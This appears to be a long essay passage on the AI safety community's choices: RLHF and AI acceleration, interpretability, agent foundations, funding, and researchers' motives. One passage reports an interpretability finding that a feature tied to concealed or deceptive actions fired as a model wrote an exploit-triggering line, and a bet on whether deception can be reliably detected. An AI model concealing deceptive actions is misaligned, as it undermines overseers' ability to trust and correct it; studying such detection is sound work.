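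The comparison of model sizes is weaker than it looks. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that InstructGPT had been trained on the raters' preferences, so it may have learned to please those particular raters. Ngo wrote at first that this didn't change his point much, but later accepted that it could bring the hundredfold difference in size "a long way down". He still thinks Christiano should have discussed the result, because Christiano had helped publish it shortly before ChatGPT came out.

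Even if Ngo is right that ChatGPT needed RLHF, somebody else might have developed the method a little later. One commenter on *What just happened?* estimated the community's total effect on AI progress at two to four years at most, because the necessary computing power was already coming. Another listed Google Brain, Facebook's AI laboratory and Nvidia among the places where work would have continued. Ngo answers that in 2022 the people most likely to build a chatbot if OpenAI didn't were at DeepMind and Anthropic, and they too said they were motivated by safety. Each group could tell itself that holding back alone would achieve nothing, but if all three had held back, they might have caused a real delay.

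Whether a delay would have been good is a separate question. Suppose, with invented dates, that safety research begins in 2020 and becomes *m* times as useful in the last stretch before AI is dangerous, because researchers can then study systems close to the dangerous ones. With RLHF, AI becomes dangerous in 2030 and the last stretch takes four years. Without it, AI becomes dangerous in 2031, but developers have an overhang to use up and the last stretch takes only two. If an ordinary year of research counts as 1, the totals are

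6 + 4*m* with RLHF, and 9 + 2*m* without it.

RLHF helped if *m* is more than 1.5. But if the last stretch would have taken three years either way, the totals are 7 + 3*m* and 8 + 3*m*, and RLHF did harm whatever *m* is. So people can agree about everything RLHF has done so far and still disagree about whether it was a mistake.

Much depends on whether early progress slows the final stage of AI development. A commenter defending the overhang argument said that reaching a given level of capability sooner means reaching it with less computing power, so progress from there is slower. This should hold even if AI systems start improving their own software. But ChatGPT also attracted investment in chips, which increased the supply of computing power. Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment made up 39 per cent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Another commenter thought the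 attempt to use up the overhang was about as badly timed as possible, because AI may start improving itself just as investment in hardware is growing fastest. Marks thinks most of Christiano's defence has held up, but considers the overhang argument bad or half-baked.

RLHF and similar work may also have made AI systems safer. Marks thinks current models could do a lot of damage but mostly refrain from it. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than he expected, but attributes most of this to luck. Marks also points out that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, so almost any progress on alignment will make the products easier to sell. He concludes that a commercial side effect doesn't show that the research was a mistake. Another commenter made a similar point but drew the gloomier conclusion that if companies can't deploy a model until it behaves, making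 it behave earns them the money to build the next one.

People disagree partly because they compare the community with different alternatives. One commenter thought alignment would be further ahead at today's level of AI capability if everyone who cared about safety had refused to work on capabilities. Another thought alignment would be further behind if the community had never existed. Both could be right, because the community may have done more good than harm and still have done much worse than it could have.

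Ngo doesn't claim to know whether speeding up AI was bad for the world. He is more confident that people reasoned badly, though he has had to correct some of his evidence. He had cited OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which describes how models improve with size, as proof that Amodei wouldn't hold back even research that obviously sped up AI. Commenters replied that the paper's release had been delayed by about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo withdrew the claim. His is still the fullest available account of how safety researchers came to build chatbots, but he relies partly on memory and on guesses about other people's motives.

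### Interpretability before and after it was popular

Ngo has suggested that a capabilities researcher who cared about fundamental knowledge might have invented mechanistic interpretability without thinking about safety. But Chris Olah, the person most responsible for the subject, was thinking about safety before he did his best-known work on circuits, the small groups of connected units that carry out a recognisable step inside a network. In 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early attempt to turn worries about AI accidents into practical research questions.

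Still, Olah may have been driven mostly by curiosity. In a forum discussion about defining alignment research, someone who had talked to him was confident that he cared about alignment, but couldn't tell whether this was 90 per cent of his motivation or 10 per cent. They guessed that curiosity played a larger part for Olah than for most alignment researchers, and didn't think that was a coincidence. Olah seems closest to the students in Grant and Berry's experiment who both liked the task and wanted to help the band, and we can't tell from his career which motive he could have done without.

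A better test of Ngo's claim is to look at people who didn't think about safety at all. There were far more of them, and many must have been curious. Ngo recalls that before mechanistic interpretability, machine learning researchers were strongly attached to treating networks as black boxes, which suggests that curiosity hadn't led many of them to look inside. They may have been curious but lacked encouragement, since their community rewarded better benchmark scores. But language processing researchers complain that newcomers from AI safety reinvent their methods, so some of the techniques evidently originated outside AI safety. Curiosity alone would probably have produced parts of mechanistic interpretability, but perhaps not a large group of people trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

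The AI safety community helped provide that group, and many of the group's members went to work on sparse autoencoders. Early researchers had run into the problem that a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that addresses this by learning to rewrite the first one's activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Researchers hope each item will have one meaning that a person can understand, such as "this text is in French" or "the user is angry".

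Sparse autoencoders often produced readable lists of features, but that didn't make the lists useful. Google DeepMind's team tested whether the method could help detect harmful requests. In 2025 it reported that a much simpler classifier, trained directly on the network's activity, did better on unfamiliar examples. This was one reason the team moved on from sparse autoencoders. Even hundreds of sound and original papers on a method can leave open whether it is relevant until somebody compares it with an easy alternative.

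Ngo mainly praises what Olah's team did before this, such as the early papers on circuits and the research on induction heads, which are parts of a language model that help it continue a pattern it has seen in the text. He doesn't extend this praise to sparse autoencoders or to the typical interpretability paper. Marks says many interpretability researchers consider their own field unhealthy and full of shoddy work, so neither he nor Ngo thinks much of the average paper. They differ mainly on how to identify the good papers, with Marks relying on practical tests and Ngo looking for a deeper understanding.

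Ngo thinks the best interpretability work was done before the field became popular. That may be because the first people in any subject get to make the easiest large discoveries, so it doesn't show that the later arrivals did harm. It does suggest that newcomers who joined because interpretability was popular couldn't expect to match the discoveries that had made it popular. The problem was also discovered within the community, since the DeepMind team was part of it and published results that counted against the team's own work.

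By 2026 companies were using interpretability to examine new models before release. A commenter on *What just happened?* noted that the safety report for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a whole section based on these methods. Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes how an internal feature associated with concealed or deceptive actions became active as the model wrote the line that set off an exploit. This looks like a fairly important practical success.

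Another commenter was more doubtful, and offered to bet $90 against $10 that people will eventually agree that no technique of this period came close to reliably tracking deception. The commenter was impressed that the methods could find a model thinking explicitly about deceiving someone, but thought they could easily miss a model that had deceived itself. Someone else was happy to take the same side of the bet, then had second thoughts about such long odds. So the subject has produced tools that companies use, but it hasn't yet done what many people hoped it would when they took it up.

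### Agent foundations out of favour and back

Agent foundations was most respected when the community was small and MIRI was at its centre. In 2015 Nate Soares explained that MIRI looked for problems people still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler. For example, a researcher might assume unlimited computing power and find that she still can't say how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent. Difficulties that remain after simplifying in this way are probably due to confusion rather than a lack of resources.

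The people who did this work had mixed motives, though most cared about AI risk. Ngo's impression is that MIRI didn't choose its problems based on how much each would advance safety relative to capabilities. He thinks this consideration became important later, when effective altruism arrived. On this account, the earliest part of the field was one of the least top-down.

Agent foundations lost favour after deep learning began to succeed. OpenAI was founded, Coefficient Giving became active in the field, and Christiano, who had co-written several agent foundations papers, argued for studying "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI that developers build without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Ngo thinks Christiano's forecast has proved correct. Large language models came much closer to AGI than most people expected, and their developers didn't have to understand intelligence to build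 them. The evidence therefore supported the community's shift towards experiments.

However, Ngo thinks Christiano's framework left out the possibility that a theory of agents could help people align a system whose developers had no such theory. Similarly, an engineer can use the science of metal fatigue to inspect an old bridge even if its builders had never heard of it. Christiano treated a deeper understanding of intelligence as an alternative way of building AGI, so the research would seem to come too late if developers were going to build AGI without that understanding. Helping to align such a system is now Ngo's main reason for working on agent foundations. The work could therefore be relevant, though a good enough theory may not exist.

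A commenter on an earlier post of Ngo's doubted that intelligence has a simple theory. The commenter argued that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics, so any neat theory will have to make wildly unrealistic assumptions, and studying human minds would be more relevant. The reply was that motion looked too complicated before Newton, and life before Darwin. People can't easily tell whether a subject is messy or they just don't understand it yet. This is a fair warning against giving up early, but the two examples don't show how often the search for a simple theory succeeds, because nobody has a list of the people who looked for one where there was none.

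Only a handful of academics and MIRI staff have seriously looked for such a theory, while enormous effort has gone into improving deep learning. The lack of a breakthrough is therefore only weak evidence that none is possible. For a time, MIRI also kept new research private by default in case the results helped to advance AI capabilities. That may have been responsible, but it makes MIRI's achievements hard for outsiders to judge.

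One early contributor to agent foundations doubts that it has much connection with today's AI systems. This doubt is useful evidence because the contributor loves the subject and helped create it, and so has every reason to exaggerate its importance. The contributor also mentioned strongly disliking overselling.

Yet some researchers have applied ideas of this kind to neural networks. A commenter on *What just happened?* listed some of their papers, several of which concern Newcomb-like problems, where other people, or copies of the agent, can predict what it will do. In one version, an AI plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Under causal decision theory it should defect, because its choice can't affect what the copy does. Under other theories it should cooperate, because the copy will make the same choice. According to one paper's title, the language model Kimi favored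 causal decision theory more after reinforcement learning on games like this. Companies already run many copies of the same model, so it could matter in practice which theory those copies act on. But a few such papers don't show that agent foundations will make the copies safe.

People disagree about the current standing of agent foundations. One commenter complained that nobody offers Scott Garrabrant, a leading researcher in the field, podcasts or talks. A YouTube search had turned up plenty of talks and interviews for Ngo but only a couple of presentations for Garrabrant. Habryka replied that Garrabrant is very well respected in his circle, and others thought his work was too technical for a large audience. Someone who wants to work on agent foundations may therefore get the respect of colleagues but not public attention.

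Ngo says that Garrabrant, Abram Demski, davidad and a few others are making very important progress, but he finds it hard to convey why. He offers as evidence that he started out doing very different research and has kept moving towards agent foundations. This is unlikely to persuade Marks, but Ngo, who is mentoring several MATS fellows, says he will reconsider his focus if he hasn't made significant progress by the end of 2026.

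### Judging the researcher or the research

Agent foundations also provides a recent example of how approval of a person can affect what work gets done. *Richard Ngo's Shortform* describes how an organisation called Resolution offered Ngo a senior position doing agent foundations research. He had talked to three people there, including Geoffrey Irving, and signed the offer. By his account, Resolution later withdrew it because his publicly expressed political opinions might have made it harder to hire other researchers, not because of the quality of his research.

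An employer has some reason to think about this, because a new organisation needs people who are willing to work together. A funder deciding on one person's project has much less reason to, but still has to decide how much the applicant's commitment to AI safety should count. The forum discussion that mentioned Olah was partly about how funders should make that decision.

One participant wanted to define alignment research by motive. Work by people trying to align AGI would count as alignment research, and work by people who are simply curious about neural networks would count as basic science. The participant thought motives were easier to judge than long-term effects, since people usually state their motives. Someone objected that readers would then have to search a paper's author on Facebook to find out whether it was alignment research. Worse, they said, grants, mentoring and workshop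 invitations would go to people who "express the right shibboleths".

The first participant answered that grantmakers should judge whether the proposed research seems useful, whatever the applicant's intentions. The definition was meant for advising researchers, not for deciding whom to fund. The two therefore agreed about grants, but they disagreed about whether caring about AI risk makes people do more useful work. The objector would rather an interpretability team hired someone fascinated by neural networks than someone who cared deeply about AI going well but found the networks dull. A third person preferred the candidate who cared about AI going well, citing Marks's attempts to make interpretability useful, but admitted that these built on work by people who hadn't started from a goal.

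Habryka took a harsher view of Olah's research, calling it interesting but close to irrelevant to alignment, and said that motivation basically explained this. When someone asked whether he had inferred the irrelevance from Olah's being mainly curious, he said no, and that his view came from a detailed understanding of the alignment problem. The two statements are compatible, since a motive can explain why research is irrelevant without being evidence that it is. But a funder who knows both the motive and the research can easily mistake the explanation for evidence.

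It is also easy to misjudge someone's views from their allegiances. Habryka gave a long and varied list of work he considered relevant, including Christiano's theoretical work, debate and Redwood Research. Another participant had predicted that he would consider only work in MIRI's style relevant and would think even this was progressing too slowly to matter, but admitted the mistake.

A funder might want to support alignment research and reject capabilities research, but RLHF was both. In a comment on another forum, Ngo doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between the two, and asks how people can then think one is extremely good and the other extremely bad. One of the researchers behind the study *Safetywashing* replied to *What just happened?* with a partial solution. *Safetywashing* found that about half of the safety benchmarks it tested, including benchmarks for human preferences,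 were highly correlated with general capability. A funder could ask applicants to report this correlation, which would show whether a test measures anything besides capability. It wouldn't show that the research advances capabilities, since a more capable model may do better on a safety test for many reasons.

Funders also get less help from independent reviewers than they would in an older field. Transformer describes how AI safety researchers can train, find funding and publish their own work without leaving the community. Jacob Hilton, who worked on WebGPT and now runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. Working this way is faster, but a funder who wants an outside opinion may find that no outsider has read the work.

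Ngo suggests judging researchers, whatever their allegiance, by whether they say publicly which beliefs their important decisions rest on and admit it if those beliefs turn out to be false. A funder could ask for this in an application. Someone starting on RLHF in 2018 might have written that it was a first step towards debate, and that they would stop if nobody had taken the next step within five years. In 2023 the funder could have checked whether anyone had, without working out what would have happened without the applicant's research or whether the applicant was sincere.

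How much weight a funder should give to a researcher's allegiance depends on how well reviewers can judge the work itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of proposals from committed members of the community are useful, compared with 20 per cent from other people. Suppose also that good reviewers approve 70 per cent of useful proposals and 20 per cent of useless ones. An outsider's approved proposal then has a 47 per cent chance of being useful, compared with 14 per cent for a member's rejected proposal, so the funder should go by the reviews.

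If reviewers can barely tell useful proposals from useless ones, and approve 55 per cent of the useful and 45 per cent of the useless, the outsider's approved proposal has a 23 per cent chance of being useful and the member's rejected one has a 26 per cent chance. Allegiance then predicts usefulness better than the reviewers' decision does, though still poorly. Sparse autoencoders were closer to the first case once people had compared them with simpler methods. Agent foundations is still much closer to the second, so funders there will be tempted to judge proposals by who the applicant is, and young researchers with unusual ideas and no friends in the field will find it hardest to get their ideas considered.

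## How an individual researcher can weigh the two

A researcher who takes up the wrong problem may lose several years, which is more serious than the money a funder loses by backing the wrong person. Even if she switches to the right problem, she gives up some of the knowledge that made her good at the old one.

### What it costs to change direction

Ryan Hill and colleagues studied how changing direction affects the impact of researchers' work in *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They measured how far millions of papers and patents were from the same people's earlier work, which for papers meant comparing the journals that scientists cited. The further people had moved, the less impact their new work had on average, a pattern Hill and colleagues call the pivot penalty.

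People who choose to move may be unusual. Some have run out of ideas, which would make moving look worse than it is, and others have spotted an exceptional opportunity, which would make it look better. Hill and colleagues therefore studied people whom events had pushed out of one area or pulled into another, including those who took up COVID-19. They found a penalty there too, so weak researchers drifting between topics can't explain the whole penalty. Someone who joins AI safety because an argument convinced her is a bit like the scientists who took up COVID-19, since she has a good reason to think the work is urgent but hasn't trained for it.

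In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer praised the working paper's data but thought the paper contained too little about the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards, or changes in what journals want, might explain some of the penalty. The missing benefits matter a great deal here because a researcher who leaves a minor topic for an important one may do more good while other scientists cite her less, and a penalty measured by impact on other researchers wouldn't show this.

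In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, estimated how much money it takes to make scientists change topic. He studied targeted calls for proposals from the NIH, the American medical research funder. These calls typically set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as treatments for opioid abuse. NIH staff told him that they use the calls to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants, which makes the calls fairly similar to a request from the AI safety community to work on something neglected.

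Myers analysed more than 20 million pairs of scientists and calls, covering about 140,000 scientists who could have applied. On average, a scientist had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of applying to a given call. He counted a scientist's earlier papers as close to a call if both made heavy use of the same rare topics. This closeness affected whether scientists applied far more than the money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the closest 1 per cent had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

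Myers illustrates the cost of changing direction with a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys, while a project at the average distance from the scientist's current work would be a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. He estimates that scientists would want about four times as much grant money to choose the HIV-related project over the dengue trial. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier version of the paper, in which he put the difference at an extra $1 million a year. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) says a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change direction by 30 per cent. He knew of no grant meant simply to let a laboratory change its focus.

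These amounts are unlikely to apply to AI safety. Single pieces of biomedical equipment often cost more than $100,000, while many AI safety researchers need little besides computing power. But a researcher who changes topics would still lose specialised knowledge and a sense of which leads to follow. Someone who works on sparse autoencoders would keep most of this if they moved to another kind of interpretability, but very little if they moved to agent foundations.

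The scientists who did move didn't obviously do worse work. Myers compared people with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners of targeted grants published more than losers, and on subjects closer to the call, though both effects faded after four to five years. With the fullest set of controls, winning either a targeted grant or an ordinary one raised the average impact factor (a citation-based measure) of the journals people published in by about 7 per cent. Each figure could be off by 5 or 6 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the two kinds of grant.

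But the scientists Myers studied chose to apply, after reading a call and judging that they could do the work. Myers concludes that the greater productivity of the scientists who pursue targeted research may more than offset its extra cost, although in the 2018 version the costs and benefits had looked about equal. A fellow who changes topic because her mentors disapprove of the old one hasn't judged that she can do the new work, so she may lose more by switching than those applicants did.

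Some of the applicants may also have been about to change topics anyway. In Sweden, scientists who applied for one foundation's targeted grants moved towards its topics more than similar scientists who didn't apply, but the winners moved no faster, on average, than the losers. If that is typical, people change direction when they decide to apply, and the money affects what they study less than funders hope.

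### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher thinks the problem her community recommends has a 0.4 chance of being worth solving, and her own favourite has a 0.15 chance. She would do her best work on her own problem, with a quality of 1, and work of quality *q*, between 0 and 1, on the approved one. If a problem is worth solving, the value of her work on it equals the quality of that work. To compare the two, she also has to estimate the value of her work if the problem isn't worth solving.

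| Work on the wrong problem | Value of approved problem | Value of own problem | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| is merely wasted | 0.4*q* | 0.15 | approved, if *q* is above 0.375 |
| does harm on either problem | 0.1*q* | −0.275 | approved, at any *q* |
| does harm only on the approved problem | 0.1*q* | 0.15 | own, at any *q* |

The harm in the last two rows is half as large as the good that equally skilled work would do on a worthwhile problem. The approved problem is then worth 0.4*q* − 0.6 × 0.5*q*, or 0.1*q*. Her own problem, if it can also do harm, is worth 0.15 − 0.85 × 0.5, or −0.275.

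People who think that safety research rarely backfires assume something like the first row. Rohin Shah's view that incremental work reduces risk on the whole is close to this. On that assumption, the researcher should work on the approved problem even if her work on it is less than half as good, and only a very large pivot penalty would change the answer.

The answer is less clear if the approved problem is crowded. If so many people work on it that her contribution adds only half as much, its value falls to 0.2*q*, and she needs a *q* above 0.75.

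The choice also depends on how long the grant lasts. Suppose her *q* is 0.3 in the first year after moving, 0.6 in the second and 0.9 in the third. The approved problem is then worth 0.12 on a one-year grant, less than the 0.15 for staying with her current problem, but an average of 0.24 a year on a three-year grant. So she might be right to refuse a one-year grant to move but accept a three-year one.

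Wei Dai's worries fit the second row, because he thinks curiosity and good intentions can both do damage. In that row, working on her own problem is worse than doing nothing, so the direction of a researcher's work matters much more than its quality. This assumes that poor work also does less harm. If a wrong choice does 0.5 of harm however good the work is, the approved problem is worth 0.4*q* − 0.3, which is positive only if *q* is above 0.75. A researcher who would be mediocre at the approved problem should then work on neither problem, and a community keen to recruit may not tell her so.

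The third row is closest to Ngo's position. He thinks that community-approved work such as RLHF sped up AI, and that people who pursue fundamental knowledge typically do good. Wei Dai's argument about legible problems also supports the third row if the community mostly approves of legible ones. In either case, companies act on the approved work, while the researcher's obscure problem is harmless partly because nobody uses the results. If she is fascinated by making models more capable, she belongs in the second row.

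Small changes in the estimates can reverse the result in the third row. If the approved problem has a 0.44 chance of being worth solving instead of 0.4, and she can do her best work on it, its value rises from 0.10 to 0.16 and it beats her own. The same happens if wrong work does 0.4 times as much harm as good work does good, instead of 0.5 times. Nobody can estimate such things to within a few hundredths, so a researcher in this row shouldn't be very confident in the result.

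In the second and third rows, *q* doesn't affect the choice. Studies of motivation and the pivot penalty are mostly about *q*, so they can settle the choice only for people who already believe that failed safety research is harmless. Everyone else would do better to find out who might use their results.

Her estimates of 0.4 and 0.15 may both be unreliable. If she bases the 0.4 on what people around her seem to believe, it is only as good as the community's past choices, which have been mixed. The 0.15 may be too high, because people easily overestimate the importance of a problem they enjoy.

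### How much depends on the researcher's position

A student is usually in a good position to try an approved problem. She has little specialised knowledge to lose, and beginners rarely do much good or harm, so a wrong choice may set her back only a few months. The American Economic Association says that changing direction becomes harder once scientists have begun their careers.

However, a student is also the least able to judge whether the 0.4 is right, and she depends heavily on the people who give her that number. Transformer describes MATS as nearly as competitive to get into as Harvard, so disappointing a mentor can seem very risky. Universities are another route, since computer science departments have become much more interested in safety, but Naomi Saphra says academia "is not hurting for students" either.

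Myers's data suggest that, at least in medicine, new investigators are less eager than established ones to follow a funder's priorities. They accounted for about 20 per cent of the applications for targeted grants that he examined and 26 per cent of the ordinary ones. Perhaps established scientists can more easily take time away from their usual topics, or perhaps they are better at finding funding opportunities.

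A student's dependence can also stop her from learning what she needs to know. According to *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk*, the fellows who are most confused about why AI is dangerous are the least likely to say so, because it feels like admitting they don't belong. The post also accepts that understanding comes partly from working with good mentors, running experiments and hitting dead ends. So it seems reasonable for a student to start on an approved problem before she fully understands the case for it, as long as she tells somebody what she doesn't understand. Otherwise she may run experiments for three months and still be just as confused.

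An independent researcher may know her own problem better than anyone else. But she depends on savings, short grants and her reputation, and she can lose years to a mistake because she has no colleagues nearby to ask what the project is for. *AGI safety career advice* suggests that people without a mentor choose research with fast feedback. It also tells junior researchers to assume that conceptual research is useless until it leads to code or proofs. Following this advice would keep her from fooling herself for long, but it would also rule out much of the philosophical work that Wei Dai considers neglected. It would keep her on problems that are easy to make progress on, which John Wentworth describes as working under the streetlight.

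More generous funding might not be enough to change this. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered a nationally representative sample of academics hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms. Longer grants made academics more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. An independent researcher has nothing like tenure, so even with a three-year grant she might choose a project that will look good when she next applies. Longer and larger grants also made academics care less about speed, which Myers and Tham take as a sign that much of the racing in science is for resources. Real grants might have different effects.

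People who choose independence are also unusual. *Taking AI risk seriously (thoughts by Critch)* is a write-up of conversations with Andrew Critch, of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. A commenter on the write-up worried that the path it recommends favours people with savings, strong motivation and a tolerance for isolation, and loses those who are drawn first by interesting problems. The commenter admitted to overstating their view. If the worry is right, though, the field is losing people who might have come to care about the cause as well as the problems, and people with both motives did best in Grant and Berry's studies.

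A company employee knows things that outsiders don't, such as how the newest models behave before release. She relies on one employer for her salary, computing power and permission to publish. Her mistakes can also do more damage, because the company can build her results into a product within months. This makes the third row of the table more plausible for her than for the other two, even though good colleagues and equipment probably give her a high *q* on the approved problem.

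Her judgement is also under more pressure. Some career experts warn people to assume that their workplace will affect them psychologically. An employee might come to care less about safety because her colleagues care less about it, without ever hearing an argument she would have accepted before she joined.

Like approval, fear could mislead a researcher. In *What just happened?*, Ngo suggests that some people favour arguments for important-looking projects because they are afraid of not fulfilling their potential.

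An employee with two years' savings may be freer than an independent researcher whose grant ends soon, because the employee can say that a project is pointless and live on her savings if she loses her job over it.

### Advice for people who are starting out

Critch has advised junior researchers who worry about AI to pursue career growth and AI safety as separate aims. He thinks someone who takes a job in capabilities research to build her skills should say so, because he fears she will otherwise start pretending, to herself or to others, that the job is relevant to safety. The advice seems good because it gives her less to rationalise. It also makes her progress easier to judge each year, since she can tell whether she has learned anything much more easily than whether she has reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

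A commenter objected that the two kinds of research are hard to separate. For example, systems that learn from less data are more capable, but people could also teach them human values more easily. That is true, but it matters mainly for classifying research. A junior researcher can be honest about why she took a job even if nobody can say which kind of research she does. Critch's advice doesn't address the harm she might do by speeding up AI, which is probably small for most beginners but grows as they get better.

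Others advise people to learn more than they produce early in a research career. One commenter had met people who were extremely good at absorbing material but got completely lost when they had to find a problem nobody had written about. A student who works only on problems her mentors give her could end up in the same position. If she tried a small project of her own, even a bad one, she would learn fairly soon whether she can choose problems at all.

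A forum member with experience of the field thought that people who found AI risk both important and interesting, and who coped well with social change, had gone on to do very valuable research. The same person considered recruits who find it important but lack either the curiosity or the social resilience a "red flag", because they can use up a lot of resources while making simple mistakes. Someone replied that awareness of this problem explains why the Center for Applied Rationality did not teach AI risk at its introductory workshops on clear thinking.

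The warning fits the finding that a good cause doesn't make up for an unwanted task, but it is one person's impression, and someone who expects such recruits to fail will notice those who do. Another commenter guessed that the 4 per cent of people who choose their work most strategically produce about 64 per cent of a field's important advances, but still favoured letting the field grow because everyone else would contribute the other 36 per cent. The percentages come from applying the 80–20 rule twice, so they are weak evidence.

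Using the warning to choose applicants could easily exclude people whose interest would have developed later. A newcomer can more safely apply it to herself. If she is convinced that the problem matters but finds the work boring, she could look for a part of it that she likes before she commits to years of work. If she couldn't bear to lose the friends she has made in the field, she should probably keep up some of her earlier friendships too.

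Ngo's rule of choosing as if for many people changes the comparison of the two problems. Suppose ten researchers each have a different favourite problem, with an independent 0.15 chance of being worth solving. If all ten follow their interest, there is an 80 per cent chance that at least one favourite is worth solving, compared with 40 per cent for the approved problem. The rule therefore favours curiosity if wasted work is harmless. But if each wrong choice does 0.5 units of harm, the ten can expect to do 2.75 units of net harm between them. The 80 per cent figure also depends on their favourites being independent, which is doubtful if they all got their tastes from the same few books and blogs.

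His other rule, that people should say in advance what would change their minds, takes little effort to follow. A student might write that she works on a particular fault in AI systems because she expects companies to delay releases over it, and that she will reconsider if two companies release models despite it. She should show this to someone whose approval she doesn't need. The rule works less well for problems where evidence that could change a researcher's mind is unlikely to arrive within a decade, and a researcher can always make her condition so vague that nothing meets it.

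A researcher who reconsiders her problem doesn't have to change it. Suppose she has worked on it for three years, does work of quality 0.9, and now thinks the problem has a 0.3 chance of being worth solving. A newly approved problem has a 0.4 chance, but her work on it would average 0.6 for the first few years. If work on a problem that isn't worth solving has no value, the expected value of staying is 0.27 and that of moving is 0.24. With a pivot penalty like this, B in Wei Dai's dialogue could accept each of A's arguments and still have good reason to stay until another problem is much more likely to be worth solving.

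All this advice comes from people whose circumstances may differ from the reader's. *Career Advice*, a guide for people who want to work on responsible AI, recommends that readers identify exactly where its advice doesn't fit them, for instance because they value job security more than its author does.

### Telling an adopted goal from a wish for approval

A researcher who wants to know whether her motivation is introjected or identified could start with Grant and Berry's questionnaire, which psychologists have used in studies. The questions below are more specific to research, but nobody seems to have tested whether the answers predict anything.

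A researcher can test her motives by imagining that another team solved her problem tomorrow. If she has made the goal her own, she should be mostly relieved. She will be disappointed if she wants admiration, but also if she simply loves the problem, because somebody else has had the fun of solving it. To separate these last two motives, she can ask whether she would do the work if nobody ever saw it. One forum member used to do machine learning unpaid and unpublished, long before AI drew so much attention.

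She might also ask whether she would make the same choice if she believed the opposite of her main reason for it. Another forum member knows people who work on capabilities because international cooperation on AI seems hopeless and others who do so because it seems possible, and also knows people who work on safety for each of those reasons. Each may have a consistent argument, but if a researcher would have taken her job with either belief, the belief probably isn't why she took it.

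For a third test, she can imagine that the people she most admires have lost confidence in her topic and haven't said why. They may know something she doesn't, so it would be reasonable for her to lose some confidence too, and doing so wouldn't by itself show that she wants approval. She can then imagine that they told only her, and that nobody would ever find out whether she had followed them. If she would drop the topic in the first case but keep it in the second, she is responding to what people will think of her.

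All these questions rely on honest introspection, which may not be enough if, as Jan Kulveit argues, incentives change what people sincerely believe. Past behaviour is harder to reinterpret, so the researcher could look up what she did the last time she found a mistake in a post by somebody important, or compare her private notes on a project with what she wrote in the grant application. A friend outside the field could also answer the questions about her, and the two could discuss where their answers differ.

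A researcher who finds that she mostly wants approval still doesn't know whether to change problems. Her motive affects the comparison only through the quality of her work and her estimates of what is worth solving and what might do harm. She could keep the problem and ask someone who gains nothing from her choice to redo those estimates.
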